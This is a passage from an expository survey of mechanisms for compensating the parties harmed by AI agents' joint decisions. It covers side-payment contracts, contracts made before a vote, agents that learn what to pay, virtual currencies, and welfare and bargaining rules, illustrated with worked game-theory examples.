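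The alternative, which draws on Ronald Coase's work, is to create tradable permits to cause harm. If the permits cover all the harm and trading costs nothing, the result is Pareto efficient. An authority that caps the harm has to choose the cap but not the price. If the village owned the permit for A, it would ask for at least 5, and the cities would refuse because A is worth only 4 more to them than B. If the cities owned the permit, they would build at A unless the village could pay them more than 4 to choose B. The village would then have to pay to avoid harm, so an efficient result doesn't guarantee compensation.

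A payment can also go to the wrong party. Suppose Ana's travel assistant gives up a hotel room that she values at 40 dollars more than the next best one, and another traveller's assistant pays 50 dollars for it. Ana gains 10 dollars if she gets the money. If the company that runs her assistant keeps it, she loses 40, and the company would profit even from a payment of 10 dollars, which wouldn't cover her loss. The same thing can happen when the principal is a firm, which might accept money for a schedule that makes one employee work at night. The group could count compensation as paid only once it reaches the person who bears the loss, but the agents would need to know who that is, and a firm's agent may have no reason to tell them.

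Finally, the costs of arranging compensation can exceed the gain. Suppose a road would bring benefits of 1.2 million dollars and cost 10,000 households an average of 100 dollars each, or 1 million dollars in total. If it costs another 30 dollars to find each household, check its claim and pay it, total costs rise to 1.3 million dollars, which is more than the benefits. Schmitz and Zerbe warn about such costs on the basis of empirical cost-benefit studies. Paying every household a flat 100 dollars without checking would save much of the expense, but it would overpay some households and underpay others, so some would still lose.

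### What AI agents change

AI agents could help most easily by lowering transaction costs. If software cut the cost of finding, checking and paying each household from 30 dollars to 5, the road's benefits would be 1.14 times its costs and compensation would be affordable. Agents could also arrange payments for losses too small for people to negotiate over. The agents would need a currency they all accept, a way to establish whom each one represents, and a way to enforce promises.

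*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, 2025) discusses these needs. In one scenario, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for different users. One gives way and receives payment in a virtual currency, which it can spend on another request that matters more to its user. The paper suggests that a separate currency could partly shield the human economy from a crash among agents that trade faster than people can intervene.

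They also propose giving every user the same starting amount of this currency, building on Ronald Dworkin's theory of distributive justice. Agents would use it to bid for shared resources such as processor time. Ideally, no user would prefer another's resources and leftover currency to their own. Equal starting amounts would reduce the advantage of rich users. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more effectively, and that people without agents would need some other protection.

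If users can buy more of the currency with dollars, their holdings won't stay equal. If they can't exchange it for dollars and can spend it only on processor time, it won't make up for a lost hotel room.

Identity matters because paying agents to give way gives people a reason to invent agents. Someone could register ten assistants that all request the same hotel room, then collect a payment for withdrawing each one. Tomašev and colleagues recommend verifiable credentials, which would let one agent check claims about another. Credentials can't establish that a person ever wanted the room, even when they confirm that a real person is behind the request.

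Ng and colleagues propose a way to charge learning agents for the harm they cause one another. At each step, every agent reports how much it values each possible joint action, including the rewards and charges it expects later. A VCG mechanism then selects the joint action with the highest total reported value and charges each agent for the loss it causes the others. Ng and colleagues prove that reporting honestly is an agent's best choice if the others do so too, assuming the agents know how their environment works.

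The agents must all account for future charges in the same way. In an example from Ng and colleagues, a tunnel with room for one agent leads to a treasure worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If both report these values, the first enters and pays 90. Suppose the first agent instead subtracts the 90 it expects to pay and reports 10, while the second still reports 90. The second agent then enters and pays 10, so the treasure goes to the agent that values it less. The agents must also look far enough ahead. An agent that plans 50 steps ahead won't report a harm that will reach it after 100 steps, so nobody pays for it.

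This protocol discourages harm but doesn't compensate for it, because the charges go to the mechanism rather than to the agents harmed. Ng and colleagues guarantee that no agent loses by taking part only if no agent puts a negative value on any action, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that suffers a real loss from the chosen action. Passing the charges on to that agent would bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

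To enforce compensation, agents need a record of what their principals have agreed to. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, partly meets this need for purchases. A user signs a digital mandate stating what the agent may buy, and a merchant can check it. Compensation would also require a mandate for the loser's agent, stating how large a loss it may accept and for what payment. The gainer's agent could deposit the money before the decision, with instructions to release it once the loss occurs. City 2 would then not have to trust city 1 to pay after the plant had moved, though both would have to trust whoever held the deposit.

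## Side-payment contracts between strategic agents

Side payments can lower a group's total payoff as well as raise it. This is true even if a deposit guarantees every promised payment and all agents know one another's payoffs, so that nobody can default or exaggerate a loss. Agents can still use promises strategically, because a promise to pay changes which actions are in the promiser's own interest.

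### A promise that supports cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | (0, 0) | (−2, 1) |
| Player 1 defects | (1, −2) | (−1, −1) |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, so both players defect and get −1, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both cooperated. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) adds a stage before the game in which the players can make binding promises. If each promises to pay the other 1 for cooperating, the payments cancel when both cooperate, and the payoffs stay at (0, 0). If only player 1 cooperates, it receives 1 from player 2, and the payoffs become (−1, 0) instead of (−2, 1).

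Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, because a player that switches to defecting gains 1 but loses the payment of 1. However, a payment of 1 leaves the players indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If each promises 1.5 instead, cooperating is strictly better whatever the other player does. A player also has reason to make its own promise. If player 2 promises 1.5 and player 1 promises nothing, player 1 cooperates to collect the money, player 2 defects, and both end with −0.5.

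The promises work because a player that defects against a cooperator gains 1, while the cooperator loses 2. Any payment between those amounts is large enough to deter defection and small enough to be worth offering. However, Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that side payments don't always help when an action does more harm than good.

### When a promise lowers the total

Geffner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other:

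| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Player 1 goes straight | (2, 0) | (−10, −10) |

In two equilibria, one player swerves and the other goes straight. The total payoff is 3 if player 1 swerves and 2 if player 2 does, but player 1 would rather go straight.

Suppose player 1 promises player 2 a payment of 20 if player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. The payoffs from that outcome become (−19, 22). Player 1 now does better by going straight whatever player 2 does, getting 2 instead of 0 if player 2 swerves and −10 instead of −19 if player 2 goes straight. Player 2 can foresee this and swerves, so the payoffs are (2, 0). Player 1 has gained 1 and player 2 has lost 2, and player 1 never has to pay the 20. Any promise above 11 would have had the same effect.

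If player 2 could reply, it could promise 21.5 in return for the same outcome, making the payoffs (2.5, 0.5). Both players would prefer that to (2, 0), so player 1's promise would only have increased player 1's share. But Jackson and Wilkie studied a single round in which all players make promises at the same time, with no limit on the amounts. They proved that in some games every equilibrium under these rules is inefficient.

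A single round can also leave a player worse off than it was before anyone made a promise. In another game from Geffner and colleagues, both players choose A or B:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | (0, 0) | (−2, −2) |
| Player 1 chooses B | (−2, −2) | (10, −3) |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose A, although both choosing B would raise their total payoff from 0 to 7. Player 1 would gain more than enough from that change to compensate player 2. But player 1 only has to promise 1 to make both choosing B an equilibrium, because player 2 then gets −2 from either action when player 1 chooses B. Player 1 has no reason to offer more, so if both switch to B, player 2 ends up 2 worse off than when both chose A.

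### Small promises over several rounds

One solution would be to let any player cancel all the promises before the game begins. Player 2 could then reject a promise of 1 and accept a promise of 6. Geffner and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because it lets players annul other people's binding contracts. They propose a protocol that gives nearly the same protection:

1. Each player promises payments that depend on the outcome of the game. It can promise money to other players or promise to destroy it. A cap limits how much each player can add for any one outcome in each round.
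2. The promises become public and change the payoffs.
3. The players vote on whether to continue. If all of them agree, they return to the first step.
4. If anyone refuses, the players choose their actions, with all the promises made so far still in force.

If payments are capped at 1 per round, player 1 can promise to pay player 2 1 if both choose B, and repeat this for six rounds. Each promise moves 1 from player 1's payoff for that outcome to player 2's, so the payoffs go from (10, −3) to (4, 3). The players then stop making promises and both choose B.

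Player 2's threat to choose A deters player 1 from stopping after the first round, when both choosing B is already an equilibrium and would give player 1 a payoff of 9. If player 1 stops then, its best response to A is also A, so it gets 0 instead of the 4 it would have got by continuing. The threat is credible because both choosing A remains an equilibrium throughout. A player that departs from it alone loses 2, and promises capped at 1 can't make up for that in a single round.

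The cap also prevents the manipulation in Chicken. With promises of at most 1 per round, player 1 would need 12 rounds to make going straight its best choice whatever player 2 does. Player 2 could end the process after the first round, when the outcome in which player 1 swerves would still be an equilibrium, now with payoffs (0, 3).

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose a finite game with any number of players has a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium that gives each player *i* a payoff of *u*ᵢ. Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be any payoffs that add up to the largest total the game allows, with *x*ᵢ greater than *u*ᵢ for every player. Geffner and colleagues prove that, for some positive cap, the staged game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly these payoffs. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain by departing from the plan at any point, even after another player has departed from it.

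Non-degeneracy has two parts. Any action that a player doesn't use in the equilibrium must give it a strictly lower payoff than the actions it does use. The equations that determine how often the players use each action must also have a unique solution that changes only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. These conditions ensure that small promises can't remove the equilibrium the players use as a threat.

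This condition fails in one of their examples. Two players each get 5 if both choose A, but either could switch to B without losing anything. Another outcome would give them 6 each. In the first round, player 1 promises player 2 a tiny sum if player 2 alone switches to B, and promises to destroy a tiny part of its own payoff if both choose A. These promises remove the original equilibrium, and the only one left gives player 1 about 9 and player 2 about 2. If both choosing A had given them 5.5 each, a cap below 0.25 would have prevented this.

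A second theorem covers players that can destroy money but not transfer it. They can still reach any outcome that is strictly better for everyone than the original equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could promise in each round to destroy another 0.5 if it defects while the other cooperates. After three rounds, the payoff from defecting against a cooperator has fallen from 1 to −0.5, so cooperating is the best response to cooperation. Nobody destroys any money as long as both cooperate. This method wouldn't help in the game with payoffs of (10, −3), because B is worth choosing for player 2 only if it is paid.

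These theorems show that a good outcome can be an equilibrium, but not that agents will reach it. In the six-round example, it is also an equilibrium for both players to promise nothing, stop at once and choose A. Any division of the 7 that gives both players more than zero also satisfies the conditions, including (6.9, 0.1). The players prefer different divisions, and if each aims for its own, they may get none of the 7.

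Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a default division, such as equal shares of the gain. They also argue that a bad equilibrium can't be much worse than the original one, because any player can stop the process after the first small promises. They cite evidence that players tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their interests align, but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee success. A default division would probably help most when one developer builds all the agents, because agents from different developers would first have to agree on the default, and their principals may have different ideas of fairness.

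Choosing the cap is another practical difficulty, because the theorem shows that a small enough cap exists but its proof gives no useful estimate of how small. The number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of players and in inverse proportion to the cap, so a very small cap, chosen to be safe, could make the process long even for software.

### Contracts before a vote

In the games so far, each player chooses its own action. A group that votes on a single option faces a simpler problem, because promises can depend directly on which option wins. In Kavner's model, agents first sign contracts of this kind and then vote. The full payoffs in his five-agent example are:

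| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default option | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Other option | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Other option after payments | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 17 |

Under the consensus rule, agent 5 needs every vote, so it compensates agents 1, 3 and 4 in full. If it paid any of them less, that agent would vote for the default and agent 5's payoff would drop to 3. The first four agents could block the other option, but they would still get 10 in total. All five together can't gain either, because their total is already 17, the largest available. An arrangement that no group can improve on in this way is a strong Nash equilibrium.

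In the two-site example, suppose the plant stands at B (2, 4) and moving it to A (8, 2) requires both cities' consent. In Kavner's equilibrium, city 1 pays city 2 just enough to cover its loss of 2, so the payoffs are (6, 4) and city 1 gets the whole gain of 4. If city 1 had promised 3, it could take back the extra 1 and still have city 2's vote. City 2 can't get more by threatening to vote no, because in the model an agent outside the group changing its contracts votes for the option that pays it most.

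Kavner recognises this limitation. In his example, two agents get nothing by default and can choose between payoffs of (1, 1000) and (2, 100). Agent 1 may refuse to take part unless agent 2 accepts the second option, because it objects to the size of agent 2's gain or wants to use its veto. An AI agent whose principal had instructed it to hold out for a fair share could do the same, and the agents might then not choose the efficient option.

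The timing of promises also affects whether an agreement is stable. Suppose option 1 gives payoffs of (3, 0), the default gives (0, 1), and agent 1 promises agent 2 a payment of 1 for its vote. If agent 1 can withdraw the promise while agent 2's vote stays fixed, agent 1 will withdraw it. Agent 2 will then change its vote back, and Kavner shows that no stable arrangement exists. A deposit that agent 1 can't recover after the vote would solve this.

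Kavner proves that a stable arrangement always exists under consensus and gives an algorithm that finds one in time proportional to the number of agents times the number of options. The algorithm is fast for a choice between two sites but not when the options are plans that combine many agents' actions, because the number of such plans grows exponentially with the number of agents.

For other voting rules that treat voters alike and never penalise an option for gaining support, he proves only that a stable arrangement must select an option with the largest total, not that one exists. The five-agent example shows how each offer can prompt a counteroffer under majority rule. Agents 2 to 5 could leave agent 1 uncompensated and still win by four votes to one. Agent 5 would gain 2 and the other three would lose nothing. But agent 1 could respond by promising 0.5 each to agents 2 and 3 if the default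 wins. The default would then win with their votes, and agent 1 would get 3 instead of 2. Agent 5 could then make a better offer, and so on.

Majority rule therefore weakens the protection that consensus gives to losers, since a group that needs only three votes has no reason to pay for five. Kavner provides a quick test for whether a coalition could overturn a result, which is to check for agents that have promised money for a losing option and would be equally happy if that option won. Such agents could redirect the money to someone who would then support that option. In the five-agent example, nobody has promised anything for the default, so no coalition can pay for a switch in this way.

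These results don't contradict the Green–Laffont theorem, because Kavner's arrangement isn't strategyproof. He describes his equilibrium as a refinement of strategyproofness, which seems like an overstatement. The equilibrium protects against groups that change their votes or contracts when everyone's payoffs are known, whereas strategyproofness protects against agents that lie about payoffs only they know.

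### Agents that learn what to pay

An agent that doesn't know the payoffs in advance can try to learn them from experience. Andreas Haupt and colleagues' *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) brought contracts into reinforcement learning, where agents improve by trial and error. Later work examines how agents can learn the right payments. Most of it calls the agent that offers a payment the "principal," a term from contract theory, but "payer" is clearer here because that agent may itself act for someone else.

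*Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2025) studies agents arranged in a tree, like the staff of a company. Each agent's reward depends on its own action and the actions of the agents directly below it. In every round, an agent can recommend an action to each agent directly below it and offer a payment for following the recommendation.

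The smallest payment that works is the amount the other agent would lose by complying. Suppose an agent can get 0.7 from its favourite action and 0.4 from the one the payer wants. The payer must offer at least 0.3, and does so if the action is worth more than that to the payer. The payer doesn't know this minimum, so it tries different offers. It offers 0.5 for many rounds and, since the agent usually accepts, lowers the offer to 0.25. The agent refuses, so the payer tries 0.375, and so on. Once its estimate is close enough, the payer adds a small margin and starts learning which actions are worth paying for.

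Each payer must wait until the agents below it have learned to respond sensibly. Scheid and colleagues prove that, as the number of rounds grows, the average shortfall per round from the largest possible total reward goes to zero, even though every agent maximises only its own reward. Without payments, the cumulative shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

The guarantee becomes much weaker higher up the tree, because errors at the bottom affect every agent above. After *T* rounds, the bound on the cumulative loss of an agent in layer *d*, counted from the bottom, grows roughly as *T* to the power 1 − 1/(2*d*²). To halve the bound on its average loss, an agent needs 4 times as many rounds in the bottom layer, 256 times as many in the second and about 262,000 times as many in the third. These are upper bounds, so actual learning may be faster. Scheid and colleagues ran a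 small simulation with 13 agents in three layers, five actions for each agent and random rewards. They plotted the cumulative losses against the theoretical rate but didn't measure how much of the possible total the agents achieved.

The method assumes that agents don't try to manipulate the payer. An agent that needs 0.3 could refuse every offer below 0.6 during the search and then collect 0.6 in every later round. Agents have the same incentive to exaggerate their losses when they report them directly, but here the agent misleads the payer by refusing offers.

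Actions such as polluting can also have lasting effects. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, Helou (2026) extends the search for payments to this case, with one payer and one agent. The minimum payment must now also cover the agent's expected future losses. Helou proves a similar result about the total payoff, assuming that the agent learns well and both sides see every relevant situation often enough.

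In Helou's simulation, which is simpler than his theorem, an agent travels toward a goal by a fast route that pollutes, a slow one that pollutes less, or a detour that reduces pollution but costs the agent more. Without a payment, the agent's payoff depends only on reaching the goal quickly, while the payer bears the cost of the pollution. In that case, the agent mostly learned to take the fast route. With a fixed subsidy for the detour, it took the detour more often, pollution fell and the total payoff rose. However, the experiment didn't test whether a payer can learn the right payment, because Helou set the subsidy himself to match the agent's cost.

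### One contract for unequal agents

A payer that doesn't know how capable each agent is may be unable to tailor its offers. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) studies a payer that offers all agents the same share of whatever they bring in. An agent can refuse and get nothing, or accept and receive its share but bear a fixed cost of working.

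Suppose a payer offers two agents the same share of the income each brings in. One agent can bring in 10 and the other 4, and working costs each of them 3. The weaker agent accepts only if the share is at least 75%. At that share both agents work, and the payer keeps 25% of 14, or 3.5. At a share of 30%, only the stronger agent works, and the payer keeps 7. A payer that cares only about its own income will therefore offer 30%, although the total gain after costs is then 7, compared with 8 if both agents worked.

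Tłuczek and colleagues changed the payer's objective by adding either the agents' wealth or a penalty for inequality, measured by the variance of wealth. They trained payers and agents together in the Coin Game and Gather-Trade-Build, two simulated environments in which agents have little reason of their own to cooperate. They report that the inequality penalty led to stable contracts and more equal outcomes without reducing overall performance.

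The payer also had to learn more slowly than the agents. If it adapted at once to agents that hadn't yet learned to refuse bad offers, it would cut their share to zero, leaving them no reason to work. A similar problem could arise outside a simulation if a fast-learning agent dealt with slower ones.

This approach depends on the payer's willingness to give up some income. That is plausible for a public body or a platform that wants to keep its users, but less so for an agent instructed to maximise one firm's profit.

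### Money as a record of past help

Agents that meet repeatedly can also return favours without a contract. *History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents and two steps. In the first step, agent A can help agent B, which lowers A's payoff by 0.1 and raises B's by 1. In the second, B can raise A's payoff by 9 without lowering its own. B also receives either 0 or 10 at random in the second step, averaging 5.

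If B's choice can depend only on the current situation, A gains nothing by helping, and B never expects more than 5 in equilibrium. If B can also take the past into account, it can choose to help A only if A helped first, which gives A a reason to help. The expected payoffs are then (8.9, 6). Lu and colleagues checked all the equilibria without randomisation and found that the highest total payoff was 14 without memory and 14.9 with it.

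Remembering every past action soon becomes impractical, so one proposal is to use virtual money as a summary. An agent's balance reflects the help it has given and received, and the agent can spend the money to have others take on tasks. The money is separate from the reward for doing tasks, so it is useful when agents can't transfer that reward to one another.

Because this money has no value of its own, agents will give something up for it only if they expect to spend it. In the two-step example, B loses nothing by helping A, so it has no reason to refuse a worthless coin at the end. If B lost even 0.1 by helping, it would refuse the coin in the last step. A would foresee this and have no reason to earn a coin in the first step. Virtual money should therefore work better when agents expect to keep dealing with one another or can exchange it for something useful at the end.

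### Observing actions and enforcing payment

All of these arrangements make payment automatic, but they depend on different information:

| Work | What the payment depends on | What ensures payment |
|---|---|---|
| Geffner and colleagues | The actions of all players | Promises bind as soon as players make them |
| Kavner | The option that wins the vote | Contracts take effect when the winner is known |
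| Scheid and colleagues | Whether an agent follows the recommendation | The rules of the game |
| Helou | The agent's action in the current situation | The rules of the game |
| Tłuczek and colleagues | The reward an agent brings in | The rules of the game, once the agent accepts |
| Lu and colleagues | The joint action of the agents | A system that tracks balances and limits transfers |

A vote is the easiest of these to verify, because everyone can see which option won. Actions are harder to verify. An agent that promises to search carefully for the cheapest supplier may search carelessly, and the other agent sees only the price it found. Paying for results avoids this problem but makes the agent's income depend partly on luck.

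Players must promise larger payments when they sometimes misjudge each other's actions. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma do so with probability *e*. A player that cooperates receives a promised payment *t* with probability 1 − *e*, and one that defects receives it with probability *e*. Cooperating therefore raises the expected payment by (1 − 2*e*)*t*, which must exceed the gain of 1 from defecting. With no errors, any promise above 1 is enough. With a 10% error rate, the promise must exceed 1.25, and with a 40% error rate, it must exceed 5. At 50%, no promise works, because the payment no longer depends on what the player did.

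A promise can be enforced only if the promiser can pay. If players had to deposit everything they promised, player 1 in Chicken would need more than 11 to make its threat credible. With only 5 to deposit, it would still prefer swerving, which would give it −4, to a crash, which would give it −10, and the better equilibrium would survive. But a deposit rule also restricts useful promises. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player would have to set aside more than 1 to make cooperation strictly better, even though the payments cancel when both cooperate. An agent with many such contracts could run out of money to deposit without ever making a net payment.

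## Welfare functions and bargaining solutions

Agents with no money to pay or deposit have to choose a point on the existing Pareto frontier. If the two cities accept lotteries, the frontier consists of the profiles (2 + 6*p*, 4 − 2*p*), where *p* is the probability of A, and each extra unit for city 2 means three fewer for city 1. The cities need a rule for choosing *p*.

A welfare function turns each payoff profile into one number, and the group chooses the profile with the highest number. A bargaining solution is a rule for choosing a profile based on the feasible set and the baseline, and it doesn't have to maximise a fixed formula.

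Stastny and colleagues suggest two uncontroversial requirements for a welfare function. The option it ranks highest should be Pareto efficient, and it should be impartial, so that swapping the parties' payoffs does not change its value. These requirements are enough to explain what is wrong with (1, 11) in the matching game whose other equilibrium is (15, 10). An impartial function gives (1, 11) the same value as (11, 1), and both players do better with (15, 10) than with (11, 1).

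The same argument applies to the two-site example. Swapping the payoffs of B gives (4, 2), which is worse than A (8, 2) for city 1 and the same for city 2. So if the cities can only pick a site, every impartial function that respects Pareto improvements picks A. Such functions disagree only if the cities can use lotteries over the sites.

### What each rule chooses

All payoffs in this table count from the baseline of (0, 0).

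| Rule | What the group maximises | Probability of A | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum, *u*₁ + *u*₂ | 1 | (8, 2) |
| Nash | The product, *u*₁ × *u*₂ | 5/6 | (7, 2.33) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The fraction of its best payoff that each city gets, with equal fractions | 3/5 | (5.6, 2.8) |
| Egalitarian | The smaller payoff | 1/4 | (3.5, 3.5) |
| Generalised Gini | *w* × smaller + (1 − *w*) × larger | 1 if *w* < 3/4, 1/4 if *w* > 3/4 | (8, 2) or (3.5, 3.5) |

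The sum of the payoffs is 6 + 4*p*, which is largest when *p* is 1. Their product is 8 + 20*p* − 12*p*², which is largest when *p* is 5/6. At that point, raising city 1's payoff by a small percentage lowers city 2's by the same percentage. The Nash solution therefore gives equal weight to equal percentage changes in the two payoffs, while the sum gives equal weight to equal unit changes.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each city the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 8 for city 1 and 4 for city 2. Setting (2 + 6*p*)/8 equal to (4 − 2*p*)/4 gives *p* = 3/5, so each city gets 70% of its maximum.

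The egalitarian rule maximises the smallest payoff and breaks ties by the next smallest. Without lotteries, it would pick the compromise site D (4, 3), which a weighted sum never chooses. The rule's drawback is that a small gain for the worst-off agent can outweigh much larger losses for others. Compared with A, city 1 gives up 4.5 so that city 2 can gain 1.5. In a group of a hundred agents, 99 would have to give up a large gain so that the worst-off agent could receive a tiny one.

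The generalised Gini function is a compromise between the sum and the minimum. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, define it for *N* parties as a weighted sum of their payoffs, sorted from smallest to largest, with weights that decrease along the list. Unlike the plain sum, it always rises when a better-off party gives some of its payoff to a worse-off one without ending up worse off than it. For example, with two parties, a weight *w* above 1/2 on the smaller payoff and 1 − *w* on the larger, (7, 3) scores higher than (8, 2). But the cities can't trade one for one, because each unit city 2 gains takes three units from city 1. This trade raises the function only if *w* exceeds 3(1 − *w*), so the function switches from A to the equal point at *w* = 3/4. A small change in the weight, which somebody has to choose, can therefore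 change the decision a lot.

Power means change more gradually. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, use this family of functions to combine the interests of a chatbot's user and of the model. With equal weights the formula is

*W* = [(*u*₁^*ρ* + *u*₂^*ρ*)/2]^(1/*ρ*).

When *ρ* is 1, this is the average, which ranks options as the sum does. It approaches the geometric mean, which ranks them as the product does, as *ρ* approaches 0, and the minimum as *ρ* goes to −∞. In the two-site example, any *ρ* above about 0.21 selects A. Setting *ρ* to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which selects (5.12, 2.96), between the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian points.

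Both bargaining solutions give less to a party that needs a deal more. Suppose a rich person and a poor person can divide 100 dollars and get nothing if they disagree. Every dollar is worth the same to the rich person. The poor person's utility is the square root of the amount, so 25 dollars for certain is as good as an even chance of 100. The Nash solution gives the poor person 33 dollars and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 38. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen objected that unemployed workers may agree to terrible wages because they would otherwise starve, and that their agreement doesn't make the outcome desirable. His objection seems right if the Nash product is meant as a standard of fairness. The product may still work well as a forecast of what bargainers will agree to, because people who badly need a deal do accept worse terms.

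### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, proved in 1955 that a group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities if it accepts three premises:

1. Each member's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.
2. The group's own ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent as well.

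The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require a ranking of lotteries to be complete, transitive and continuous, and to satisfy independence. Independence means that if X is better than Y, a lottery between X and a third outcome is better than a lottery with the same odds between Y and that outcome. A ranking that satisfies the axioms orders lotteries by their expected utility.

The two cities illustrate the proof. Suppose the group assigns the value *a* to site A and *b* to site B. By premise 2, a fair coin toss between them is worth (*a* + *b*)/2 to the group. Suppose also that another plant would give the cities (5, 3) for certain, which is what they expect from the coin toss. By premise 1, each city is indifferent between the plant and the toss. By premise 3, the group is indifferent too, so the plant must also be worth (*a* + *b*)/2. The same reasoning works for any odds and any pair of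 options. The group's value must therefore change at a constant rate along every straight line between payoff profiles, and only a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant, does so. The Nash product does not, because it is 16 at A and 8 at B, which average 12, but 15 at (5, 3).

The theorem does not determine the weights. A stronger version of premise 3, under which the group must accept any Pareto improvement, ensures that they are positive. Making them equal requires the further assumptions that the group is impartial and that the members' utilities share a unit. All members must also agree on the probabilities, because the premises can contradict one another when beliefs differ, as in the bets that Mongin and Critch discuss.

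Peter Diamond rejected premise 2 in 1967. Suppose two patients need the only free appointment, so the possible payoffs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An impartial group regards these as equally good. Independence then implies that a coin toss is no better than giving the appointment to the first patient outright. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second patient a chance. The Nash and egalitarian rules also rank the toss higher if the group applies them to expected payoffs.

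Harsanyi replied that individuals and groups have the same reasons to satisfy the axioms. One can also answer Diamond by changing the payoffs. If the second patient minds being passed over without a chance, losing a toss is better for that patient than losing by decree, so the toss gives a higher sum. This saves the theorem, but if one can always add such a feeling to the payoffs, premise 2 no longer rules anything out.

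Another reply is that a group that prefers a coin toss to either result will want to toss again once the coin lands. Mark Machina answered this in 1989 with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She tosses a coin and gives the treat to the winner, because the loser has already had a chance. Her behaviour is sensible, but it depends on what happened earlier, so a decision-maker that looks only at present options can't act this way.

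Sen also objected that the utilities in the theorem may not measure well-being, since they represent a person's choices between lotteries. If three outcomes give someone well-being of 16, 4 and 0, but that person is cautious and chooses between lotteries by the expected square root of well-being, their utilities for the outcomes could be 4, 2 and 0. Adding up such utilities across people would not give their total well-being. Harsanyi thought that the risks people will take for something show how important it is to them. That is a reasonable guide for one person's choices, but much weaker evidence when comparing a bold person with a timid one, who may need the same thing just as badly.

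Sen thought maximizing the sum of utilities could be unfair even if utilities measure well-being. Suppose two people share an income of 100, and the second has a disability that halves the utility of any income. If the first person's utility is the square root of income, the sum is largest when the first gets 80 and the second gets 20. Their utilities are then 8.9 and 2.2, so the person who was already worse off also gets less money. A defender of the sum can point out that an equal split would raise the second person's utility by 1.3 but lower the first's by 1.9. Anyone who still prefers the equal split gives more weight to a unit of well-being when it goes to someone who is worse off. That view is coherent, but a group that holds it has to drop one of the premises, most naturally premise 2.

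### Changing the units

Suppose city 2's agent reports every payoff in units one tenth the size, so that A becomes (8, 20) and B becomes (2, 40). The sum is now 28 for A and 42 for B, so maximizing the sum now selects B instead of A. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't depend on the units, so they still give A probabilities of 5/6 and 3/5, respectively. Under the egalitarian rule, city 1 now appears worse off than city 2 in every lottery, so the rule picks A for certain. An agent can therefore shift the decision in its favor by exaggerating its payoffs under the sum or understating them under the egalitarian rule.

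Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) explain in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* which welfare functions a group can use without comparing its members' units of payoff. They assume that an outcome better for everyone ranks higher, that small changes in payoffs don't reverse a strict ranking, and that the comparison of two outcomes depends on no other outcome except a baseline. If multiplying any one agent's gains over the baseline by a positive constant must also leave the ranking unchanged, classical results show that outcomes must be ranked by a weighted product of the gains, *u*₁^*p*₁ × *u*₂^*p*₂ and so on. Treating the agents alike makes the exponents equal. If the agents share a unit, such as a currency, the group can choose from a larger family of functions, including the sum.

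Shilov and colleagues then show that the units of payoffs can distort the price of anarchy, a standard measure of the welfare lost to selfish behaviour. It is the welfare of the best outcome divided by that of the worst equilibrium. In their example, the ratio is 6/4, or 1.5, when welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs. Tripling player 1's payoffs doesn't change anyone's incentives, so the equilibrium is the same, but the ratio becomes 13/8, or about 1.63. When welfare is the product of the payoffs, the ratio is 9/4 in both cases.

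A prisoner's dilemma reproduces these figures. Both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. Mutual cooperation has the largest total, 6. Tripling player 1's payoffs raises that total to 12, but the largest total is then 13, reached when player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. The change of units therefore alters the measured price of anarchy and also makes exploiting player 2 look like the best outcome for the group. For the same reason, an engineer who sets tolls or rewards to minimise the price of anarchy could choose a different design if the units changed.

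For one class of games, in which each agent picks a single resource and payoffs follow a power law of degree *p*, Shilov and colleagues prove that the ratio of products is at most 2^*p*. The bound also covers the long-run outcomes of agents that learn by no-regret methods, under which an agent does about as well on average as it would have done with any single fixed action. They caution that a ratio of 9/4 between products doesn't measure how much well-being the group loses, because that requires comparing the players' utilities.

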